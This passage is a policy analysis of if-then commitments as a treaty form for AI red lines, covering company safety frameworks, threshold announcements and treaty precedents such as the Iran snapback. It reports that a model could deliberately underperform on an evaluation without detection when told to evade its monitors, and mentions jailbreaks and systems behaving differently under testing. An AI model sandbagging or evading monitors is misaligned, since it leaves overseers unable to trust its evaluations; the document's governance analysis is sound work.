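# If-then commitments between states as a treaty form for AI red lines

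## What an if-then commitment is and how it differs from a ban

An if-then commitment is a promise to take specified measures if a specified condition is met, and to delay or halt work if those measures are not ready. AI companies have published safety policies in this form since 2023. The condition is usually a dangerous ability of an AI model, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the measures range from tightening computer security to stopping development. Over the same period, scientists and campaigners have pressed governments to agree on red lines, which are limits that AI systems or their developers must not cross.

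A red line on its own specifies an outcome to avoid, but not what a government must do as that outcome approaches or after it happens. States could specify those actions by making if-then commitments to one another. They would be adopting a device that companies wrote for themselves, and would have to agree in advance on much that a company can leave to its own judgment.

### The formula and a worked example

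Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, states the form plainly. Karnofsky had helped develop the idea the year before with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In his formula, a model with capability X must have safeguards Y, and if those safeguards are not ready, the developer will delay releasing the model or developing it further until they are. Without the required delay, a developer whose safeguards were late could carry on and say that it was working on them.

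His example is a model that could stand in for a human expert and talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Such a model is hard to contain. Users can often "jailbreak" it by wording dangerous requests in ways that get round its training to refuse them, and anyone who obtains its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, may be able to remove the refusals. The condition, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His notes give rough figures, such as a chance above 10 percent for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic.

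Once a model can do this, its developer may release it only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined person from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it, until it can. In practice, the developer would probably have to pause development when warning signs appear, before any model reaches the tripwire.

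It is hard to measure how close a model is to a tripwire. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and some basic equipment, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model, but nobody can run it. Testers could set laboratory tasks with harmless stand-ins, but they mostly use question sets that are easier than the real task. They reason that a model that fails the easy version is unlikely to manage the hard one. Such tests are better at showing that a model is far from the tripwire than at showing that it has reached it. Karnofsky therefore allows for a buffer, so that the measures start when the tests put the model near the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it is there.

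### Five parts of a clause

The example suits a company or a regulator. A treaty clause would have to spell out more, and it has five parts:

1. The trigger is the condition in the "if" part, here the ability to bring a novice within reach of the weapon.
2. The test is the procedure that shows whether a system meets the trigger.
3. The decision is the act by which some person or body declares, on the evidence of the test, that the system has met it.
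4. The required response is the set of measures in the "then" part, here the limits on release and storage and the pause if they are not ready.
5. The release condition is what the developer or the state must show before the response ends.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early outline of such policies for AI companies, also has five components, but divides them differently: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Limits correspond to the trigger, evaluation to the test, and protections and response together to the required response. The decision and the release condition are not separate components. The developer judges whether its model has passed a limit, and a pause lasts until protective measures have improved enough. Accountability is meant to let outsiders check on the developer, but it does not give them a say in the decision.

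Those two gaps would be serious between rival states, because each government would judge its own systems and decide when to end its own halts. Some company policies do specify when a halt ends. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, summarizes OpenAI's policy as halting further development at the "Critical" tier of risk until the company's safeguards and security controls meet a specified standard. Meeting that standard is the release condition, and a treaty would need one that the other side could check.

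### One red line, written both ways

Most red lines that scientists have proposed are flat bans. The best-known list is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Under its line on cyberattacks, no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The line itself has no condition or measure attached.

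A related red line is that AI systems must not gain unauthorized access to computer systems. As a ban, it might read: "No party shall develop or operate an AI system that gains access to a computer system without authorization, and each party shall prevent such conduct by anyone under its jurisdiction." As an if-then commitment, it might read: "Each party shall test AI systems under its jurisdiction for unauthorized access to computer systems. If a system gains such access, in a test or elsewhere, the party shall notify the other parties within a fixed number of days and halt the training and use of that system until the party has shown what caused the access and that new safeguards prevent a repetition."

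| | Flat ban | If-then commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Before a crossing | The state must prevent the crossing, by means of its own choosing. It has no stated duty to test or to prepare. | The state must test, and must have the legal power and the staff to order a halt. |
| At the crossing | The state is in breach. | The state is not in breach. It must declare the crossing and start the response. |
| After the crossing | The clause has no instructions. The general rules on broken treaties apply, and the other parties may protest, retaliate or withdraw. | The halt lasts until the state meets the release condition. Hiding the crossing, failing to halt or resuming early is a breach. |

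The middle row matters most. Under the ban, a government that reports a break-in by one of its country's AI systems is admitting a violation, so it has a reason to keep quiet. Under the if-then version, making the same report keeps it in good standing. This difference matters more for AI than for most weapons because an AI system can do things its makers never intended, so a state could break an absolute ban without anyone in the country deciding to. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers often discover a model's capabilities only after releasing it.

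A ban marks the conduct as wrong, whereas an if-then clause on its own can seem to allow it for any state willing to accept the consequences. A ban also never lets the conduct become permitted later. Negotiators can combine the two, with a ban on deliberate break-ins and an if-then clause for what happens when a system breaks in anyway.

### Capability triggers and behavior triggers

Either a capability or a behavior can trigger a red line. A capability trigger is met when a system proves able to do something, such as get into a defended network without human help, even if it has never done so. A behavior trigger is met when a system has done such a thing, in a test or in the world. In the Beijing list, the lines on self-copying, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system should not "be able to" do, while the line on power-seeking concerns actions a system takes.

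The main attraction of a capability trigger is that it can fire before any harm occurs. But the ability to find a way into a network is also useful to the network's defenders, and it reveals little about what the system will do unprompted. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues also point out that evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, since a model may show it in a slightly different setting or after further training. A behavior trigger depends on an event, which is harder to dispute. But it fires later, and if the event was a break-in outside a test, someone has already been harmed. Behavior in tests is not a safe guide either, because they also warn that advanced systems might act differently when under evaluation.

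Practice so far has focused heavily on capability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the thresholds in company policies as largely qualitative or capability-based. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the international debate on red lines also focuses on capability, while national rules in the countries it covers mostly address how people use AI. By its assessment, negotiators would struggle to find existing national practice to build on in the areas where the potential harm is most severe. Negotiators drafting a treaty clause on behavior would therefore have fewer models in company policies and domestic law than those drafting a clause on capability.

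### Whom a treaty obligation binds

A treaty obligation is a duty that a state accepts toward other states in a written agreement and that binds it under international law. The duty outlasts a change of government, and a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach. However, the duty generally does not fall directly on private companies, which build most of the leading AI systems. A government that promises a halt therefore cannot keep its promise without passing a law to impose one. It also needs an authority with the power to test the companies' systems, order the companies to stop and punish those that do not.

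The scientists at the Dialogues took a similar view. In the IDAIS Beijing statement, they asked domestic regulators to adopt globally aligned requirements and proposed making access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. The IDAIS *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* calls for developers to prove to their domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines, and says an international body could in time verify how each state carries this out.

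The clause must also cover the state's own projects. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues observe that early AI rules often left out military systems and systems still in development. If a treaty had the same exemptions, a government could halt a company's model and continue the work in a defense laboratory.

### Where the idea came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, published its outline in September 2023. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, had put the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect a week earlier. That November, in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the company's chief executive told governments that each of the policy's safety levels had an "if-then" structure, and described such policies as a prototype for regulation. METR's outline also mentions treaties, but only in a footnote, which lists them among the ways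 to enforce evaluation-based rules internationally.

The idea of red lines developed separately. The Beijing meeting took place on March 10 and 11, 2024, and senior Chinese officials who heard the proposal expressed enthusiasm for it, according to the organizers' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Bengio, Hinton and colleagues joined the two ideas in a paper that had circulated since October 2023 and appeared in *Science* in May 2024. They asked companies to make "if-then" commitments, which specify the safety measures a company would take if "red-line capabilities" turned up in its systems. These commitments were meant to serve until regulation was complete. They also wanted governments to adopt policies that trigger automatically at capability milestones, and to be ready to halt development until adequate protections exist.

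Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul that same month to publish policies of this kind, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve that had done so by December 2025. By February 2026, an international report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues had defined if-then commitments as conditional protocols that trigger specific responses when AI systems reach predefined capability thresholds. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations, including China, advised on the report. It endorses no policy, so its definition gives negotiators only a shared vocabulary. The definition covers only capability triggers.

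### The argument from disagreement, and the first objection

The main argument for if-then commitments is that people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. Karnofsky describes them as a compromise between people who think a capability like the weapons adviser could arrive any day and people who think it is far off or will never come. The first group expects the commitment to bring real safeguards soon, while the second expects it to require little beyond running tests. METR made the same argument in 2023, but added that the tests have to be accurate enough.

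The argument applies fairly well to states, since two governments can sign the same clause without sharing a forecast. But it only covers disagreement about timing. Parties can also disagree about which capability is dangerous, how sure a test must be, and how much benefit they would give up for safety. Karnofsky concedes that no such framework will be cautious enough for some people who think the risks are huge and imminent, and that others doubt whether weighing pros and cons in advance is ever useful. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) records a similar split over red lines that trigger large responses. One participant thought that lines set too early could handicap beneficial development. Another thought that making a line more concrete makes it a poorer match for the risk that prompted it. There is also a problem when each side signs because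 it expects a different future. If the trigger fires, the government that never expected it to will face a burden it had not really planned for.

The first objection is that the form permits development right up to the line. That fairly describes the early policies. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, Anthropic's 2023 policy, since revised, describes correct execution as ending in models that "just barely pass the test" for the next safety level, followed by a pause if the safeguards are not ready. The policy required a test each time effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed for a buffer of sixfold growth between the level that triggered the response and the level considered dangerous. A model that passed the trigger level just after one test could therefore grow nearly fourfold before the next, leaving a factor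 of about 1.5 for everything the tests might miss. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues ask for "large safety margins" because the tests miss things.

Some critics object to the premise, not just the margin. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* quotes one who complained that the term "responsible scaling" implies that an AI company should keep building more powerful systems by default. METR partly conceded the point in October 2023, when it edited its page after readers worried that it was presenting conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate, reliable global pause, if one were achievable.

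The objection gives less support than it seems to for a flat ban on the same conduct. A ban on unauthorized access also permits everything short of unauthorized access, and it requires no testing before that point. A ban applies earlier if it puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the Beijing statement would. A company that cannot show that its system will stay behind the line may then not proceed, even if no test has shown the system to be near it. An if-then clause can approach the same result with a wide buffer, or with a release condition that nobody can yet meet. METR contemplated this for the most extreme capabilities, where a policy might commit its maker to pause indefinitely until the science of protection catches up.

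## What AI companies promised, and what they did when a threshold was reached

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed at Seoul in May 2024, the sixteen companies each promised to set thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable, and to publish what they would do as their models came near them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below the thresholds. That promise had no exception for what competitors might be doing. But the commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds and could rewrite its own policy.

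Two of the signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, have since announced that a model had reached a threshold or was too close for them to tell. Their conduct is the closest thing to a trial of the if-then form, although each company ran its own tests, judged the results and drafted the amendments to its own promise.

### What the three leading policies require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, has four thresholds. A model crosses one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and another if it can replace the few world-class specialists a team would need to develop a new kind. The other two concern AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out disastrous sabotage, and systems that automate research, especially AI research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists the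 measures it plans to take itself and a more ambitious set it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to the ambitious set unilaterally.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI may release a model at the High level once it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the Critical level, it must also have adequate safeguards during development. OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate document on Californian and European legal requirements, but still bases its approach on the framework.

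The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The company runs tests that should warn it before a model reaches one. It then prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and its own governance bodies decide whether the argument is good enough for release.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
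|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four thresholds on weapons, sabotage and automated research | High and Critical levels in three areas | Critical Capability Levels, with earlier warning tests |
| Response | Planned safeguards and regular public Risk Reports; delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | A safety case before release |
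| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
| What excuses the company | No promise to delay if rivals are close and any of them lacks strong safeguards | May lower its safeguards if a rival builds or releases a comparable model without them | Its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

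No outside body has a veto under any of the three. Anthropic comes closest to outside control. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board, must both approve going ahead when the case for doing so relies heavily on the risk that other developers create anyway. Anthropic must also obtain a public outside review for its most capable models if it has withheld important information from the published report. The reviewers can criticize the decision but cannot reverse it.

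All three companies make some of their promises depend on what competitors do, but Anthropic and OpenAI place the burden of proof on opposite sides. Before OpenAI lowers its safeguards, it must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Lowering them must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so and stay more protective than the rival. Its safeguards therefore stay as they are if it is unsure what rivals are doing. Anthropic promises a delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one has the risk contained. Without that evidence it is not committed to a delay, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. This difference would matter a great deal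 in a treaty, because governments usually know much less about a rival's laboratories than about their own.

Self-replication is a standard item on lists of red lines, and OpenAI and Anthropic both once treated it as a trigger but later stopped. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated a model Critical for autonomy if it could survive and copy itself in the wild with minimal instruction. In April 2025 OpenAI moved self-replication to a list of research topics because it thought its account of the danger was not mature enough. Anthropic had already turned its own replication threshold into a "checkpoint" in October 2024, which would prompt more testing and preparation but no automatic safeguards. It had concluded that the ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not call for the stronger protections. Both companies had found that the ability alone was a poor reason to set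 off an expensive response, though neither was saying that self-replication is acceptable. Treaty drafters working from the scientists' lists would meet the same difficulty.

### Thresholds crossed on suspicion

Between May 2025 and September 2026, the two companies made five announcements that a model had reached a threshold or might have. In the table below, ASL-3 is the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which are sets of protections against misuse and theft.

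| Date | System | Threshold | Stated ground | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's weapons threshold for ASL-3 | Anthropic could not clearly rule it out | ASL-3 protections |
| July 17, 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's High level in biology | Precaution, without definitive evidence | High-level safeguards |
| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity | Precaution | High-level safeguards |
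| August 7, 2026 | Astra, still in development | OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity | OpenAI could not rule it out | A pause on Astra work that did not meet new security requirements |
| September 1, 2026 | Astra | The same | A positive finding | Release with restricted cyber features |

Only the last entry is a plain finding that a model could do what the threshold describes. In the other four cases, the company acted without proof. That fits Karnofsky's account of what the tests can prove, but it means the companies acted on a different trigger from the one they had written. A clause that required a positive finding would have taken effect for only one of these four models, 25 days after OpenAI began to act. A clause that takes effect when a developer can no longer show that its model is below the threshold would have matched what the companies did much more closely.

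Precaution was probably easier in the first three announcements because each came with a launch, the company had the safeguards ready, and nobody had to stop training a model. The three cases are therefore weak evidence of how a developer would treat a doubtful result if the response were a halt of several months.

On May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also amended the security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal the weights. It reasoned that the weapons danger came from large numbers of users getting round a model's refusals, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. The argument is respectable, but a rival government that saw another state narrow its obligations a week before they took effect would be unlikely to accept such an explanation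 on trust.

Companies did not always declare that a threshold had been reached when they were unsure. Anthropic's policy in early 2026 applied a threshold to models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to set out the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own, and how it had reduced them. On February 10 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like." It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models of this strength, and so did much of what crossing the threshold would have required.

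Two weeks later, a new version of the policy replaced the old thresholds. Under the July text, the threshold for automated AI research is met if models could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. Anthropic notes in the text that earlier and easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible.

### The Critical level, from OpenAI's first framework to Astra

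OpenAI's 2023 framework called for rating each model's risk twice, by running the same evaluations on a version without safeguards and a version with them. OpenAI could release a model only if the version with safeguards scored "medium" or below. If that version scored "high", OpenAI could still develop the model further. If it scored "critical", development had to stop until the score came down.

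The wording that governed Astra dates from April 15, 2025, when OpenAI made three changes that bear on it.

1. The levels now describe what a model can do, and OpenAI judges the safeguards separately. A model can therefore keep a Critical rating and go on sale. Under the 2023 rule a rating that high, after safeguards, would have stopped development.
2. The definition of Critical in cybersecurity became easier to meet. In 2023 a model had to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. The 2025 text asks for this in "many hardened real-world critical systems." An alternative test, that the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from a general instruction, stayed the same.
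3. The rule on development became a halt that lasts until OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

Another passage in OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, so it would be uncharitable to read the third change literally, as letting OpenAI end a halt by writing a document. Together, the two passages come close to the release condition that the international scientific report attributes to OpenAI. But the standard did not exist when OpenAI made the promise, and OpenAI alone would write it.

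One early reader wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the Critical cyber threshold sounded extremely high and that it was very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse at the High level had to give. The threshold was reached less than seventeen months later.

In the April 2025 text, OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra was at that level. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access, but continued work that met them. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it said a significant number of Astra tasks and its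 largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from the scores its attempts receive, were still on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring required computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of that used to run the monitored models. It had also stopped some training for two weeks, partly because of a separate incident, and it promised to revise the framework.

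OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. While working on OpenAI's test set of 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of web browsers, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the machine, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. These results fit the 2025 definition but would not have met the wording "all software projects." Astra might have met the alternative test under either text.

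OpenAI released Astra on September 3, saying that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for the previous model, and only a small group of testers would get the advanced cyber features at first. In the accompanying *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When told to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI weighed that against the improvements and went ahead. In both September posts, OpenAI applied the existing framework without mentioning the revision it had expected to make first.

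Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the duty to halt began. The framework requires a halt once a model has reached Critical, but calls for "extreme caution" and extra safeguards when a model is only forecast to reach it. By the time OpenAI declared that Astra had reached Critical, it considered the safeguards adequate, so by its own reading it had little reason left to halt. It had slowed the work in August, which was a real sacrifice. But OpenAI chose when to make the declaration, and a treaty that gave a government the same choice would let it delay the declaration until it was ready to resume work.

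It is hard to say whether the 2023 text would have blocked the release. OpenAI would have had to show that Astra with its safeguards scored no higher than "medium," a level meant for models that make attackers more productive. A later product fits the old rule less easily. In November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI began offering selected customers it had vetted a model built to find software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them. Because the model provides the dangerous capability by design, it could have met the 2023 rule only if selecting the customers counted as a safeguard. There is a serious case for such a release. OpenAI said that its researchers had used the model to find 81 high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, which the browser's maker has begun to fix. A complete halt at the Critical level would have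 denied defenders that help.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, because the danger to the world depends on what all the leading developers do. If one paused to build safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also found that it could not say in enough detail, years ahead, which tests would show whether a model had crossed a threshold or which protections would then be needed. Its earlier lists of required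 controls had proved "overly rigid," and it now prefers to ask what argument a developer must make about the risk.

The remaining promise to delay applies only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, not to those that cross the two weapons thresholds. If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. In treaty terms, the halt is released either when the developer has dealt with the danger or when somebody else has caught up. If instead all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. It promises no delay in a close race with even one careless competitor, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in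 cases the policy does not cover.

A commenter in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that if Anthropic had always meant to keep its commitments only so long as others made equivalent ones, it could have written that from the start, and that moving from an unconditional promise to a conditional one is a massive change. The criticism is largely fair, although the earlier promise was not completely unconditional. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without comparable safeguards. Version 3 turned that exception into the normal case.

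Anthropic's argument is a plausible account of incentives, but its timing is awkward. The company gave up the pledge before the pledge had required it to pause, and by its own account the situation it fears, in which it pauses and careless rivals overtake it, "has not yet arisen." Conditional promises of this kind may also stop no one if every developer makes them, because each can keep its word while waiting for the others to hold back first. Developers need a way to commit at the same time, which is one purpose of a treaty.

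The change also matters outside the company because, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks of this type have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Legislators now have one fewer example of industry practice to cite as proof that a duty to pause is workable.

In November 2026, nine months after withdrawing the pledge, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, to January, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Its chief executive described the training delay as proactive, not a response to a particular risk. OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in November. Its *Managing frontier AI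 risk* (2026) explains that it does this when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Neither company needed a written trigger to stop. But a few executives decided on these pauses and could end them at their own discretion, and a competitor could not have planned around them.

### From companies to states

A state bound by a treaty could not revise its commitments on its own, as these companies did. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and can issue another with only its board's approval after consulting the trust. Some of the revisions followed its own lapses. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer it had promised. The next version extended the interval between tests from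 three months to six and dropped the figure for the buffer. Anthropic said that the shorter interval had led to rushed work and that nobody could yet predict the right margin. Such changes may seem reasonable in a company, but a government would breach a treaty by missing a deadline and again by extending that deadline unilaterally.

The same flexibility has also been useful, and a treaty would lose much of it. Anthropic has reworded its threshold for automated AI research twice since February 2026 and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." If states had fixed the February wording in a treaty, they would have had to argue over whether "doubling the rate of progress" meant researchers' output or the advance of AI as a whole, an ambiguity Anthropic removed in April.

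A government can partly solve the problem of competition between companies by imposing the same halt on every developer under its jurisdiction, so that none loses ground to a domestic rival by obeying. It cannot impose a halt on developers abroad. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive extends the excuse to competition between states. He supports slowing down but rejects a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. A clause that released each state from its duties whenever a rival might be ahead would reproduce the gap in Anthropic's policy.

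The companies' conduct is weak evidence of how governments would behave. It comes mainly from two American developers, which chose what to publish about themselves, and all of the models were commercial. The most demanding response to a crossed threshold lasted a few weeks and stopped only part of the work. Nobody has seen what a developer does when it has crossed a threshold, expects no adequate safeguard soon and risks losing its position by waiting. A government with a military program in that situation would face pressures that none of these cases involved.

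One provision of Anthropic's policy would work better between states than between companies. For the most capable systems, it recommends that developers secure their models against the strongest attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Parties bound by such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their models. A state that joined a credible treaty would therefore reduce the security burden on the other parties, giving them a practical reason to want it to join.

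## How treaties with built-in triggers have worked

Governments have written conditional obligations into their agreements since at least 1930. In each of the five agreements in the table, governments settled in advance what would follow if a stated condition arose. None of the five concerns AI, and not all are treaties in the strict sense. The Iran clause, for example, is part of a UN Security Council resolution, and the Vienna Document is a political commitment without legal force.

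| Agreement | Trigger | Who sets it off | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council Resolution 2231 on Iran (2015) | A notice to the Council of what the sender believes is "significant non-performance" of the nuclear deal | Any state taking part in the deal | Earlier UN sanctions return after 30 days unless the Council votes to keep them off |
| Vienna Document on military exercises | An exercise of at least 9,000 troops, with a second threshold at 13,000 | The state holding the exercise | Advance notice at 9,000, foreign observers at 13,000 |
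| International Health Regulations, Annex 2 | One of four listed diseases, or a "yes" to two of four questions about any other event | The state where the event occurs | Notice to the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the state's assessment |
| London Naval Treaty (1936), Article 25 | A non-party authorizes, builds or acquires a warship beyond the treaty's limits | Any party | After three months, every party may exceed the limits as far as it thinks its security requires |
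| Catch procedure for southern bluefin tuna (2011, revised 2019) | New monitoring data, every three years | A scientific committee, which runs a fixed formula | A recommended catch limit for the member governments to adopt |

### Iran: sanctions that returned without a vote to restore them

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran limited its nuclear program and the Security Council ended its sanctions. If Iran later broke the deal, Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to bring the sanctions back. Resolution 2231 avoided this by having the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions off, so that a veto would bring them back. Sievers and Daws (2020) explain the steps in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme*. Once a participant notifies the Council of an alleged breach, the Council has 30 days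 to vote on a draft resolution that would keep the sanctions off. If no member submits a draft within ten days, the Council's president must do so. If the draft fails, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight after the thirtieth day.

A single veto, which would normally block the sanctions, would therefore bring them back, as would a draft that attracts too few votes. The default favors action because the response follows unless the parties agree to stop it. Some of the Council's sanctions committees had already used a similar default to avoid deadlock, treating a decision as adopted unless the members rejected it by consensus.

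The participants were slow to use the clause. France told the Council that Iran had stopped implementing its commitments in 2019. According to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025), inspectors found that Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent, against a limit of 3.67 percent, and had built up nearly 50 times the permitted stockpile. France, Germany and the United Kingdom opened the deal's own dispute procedure in January 2020, but the deadline for resolving the dispute was soon extended indefinitely. They notified the Council only on August 28, 2025, 51 days before Resolution 2231 was due to expire. Britain said it had offered to extend the resolution if Iran cooperated with inspectors, addressed concerns over its uranium and returned to serious talks. For years the trigger served mainly as a bargaining tool, and the approaching expiry date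 probably prompted the notification as much as any new violation did.

The voting rule worked as its drafters had planned. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that on September 19 the draft to keep the sanctions off received four votes in favor and nine against, with two abstentions. Nine votes would have been just enough to pass an ordinary resolution restoring the sanctions, but Russia and China, which voted for continued relief, could have vetoed it. They then proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months, but that draft also failed, and the sanctions returned on September 27.

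Russia, China and Iran have never accepted that the snapback took effect. After the second vote, a Russian diplomat told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (RFE/RL, 2025). In a letter circulated before the notice, Russia had argued that the participants had to go through the deal's dispute procedure first and had not done so, and that the Europeans had lost the right to complain by breaking their own obligations (United Nations, 2025). Since October 2025, the three governments have also argued that the whole resolution has expired. The Europeans respond that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions have lapsed (Security Council Report, 2026).

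The clause required only that a participant believe a violation had occurred, so the Europeans did not have to prove one. But it did not say whether a state that had itself abandoned or broken the deal still counted as a participant, which left them open to challenge. The United States had run into this problem in August 2020, when it tried to use the clause two years after leaving the deal. In a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated, the United States claimed a "fixed right" to do so because the resolution listed it by name. European governments disagreed, and the sanctions were not reimposed.

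The default also did not clearly restore oversight of the sanctions. Sievers and Daws noted in 2020 that the resolution did not specify which body would oversee restored sanctions, although they presumed that the old committee and its panel of experts would return. Setting these up again required decisions that Russia and China could block. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that the committee still had no chair in September 2026 and that the two countries had rejected all eight experts proposed for the panel. They then vetoed the panel's renewal, which eleven members supported. Britain maintains that the sanctions bind every UN member, but the Council has lost its main source of independent reports on violations. States that copied the voting rule in an AI agreement would also need to appoint and fund inspectors before anyone invoked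 it.

### Military exercises: staying just below the number

The Vienna Document's trigger looks much easier to apply because it is a troop count. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include the United States, Russia and nearly all of Europe, adopted the first version in 1990. The OSCE says the document was meant to provide early warning and openness about unusual military activity, so that a government could tell an exercise from the start of an attack. Governments had begun in 1975 by giving notice of exercises of 25,000 troops or more, with observation optional. They lowered the threshold for notice to 13,000 in 1986. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) reports that by then the thresholds were 9,000 troops for notice and 13,000 for observation.

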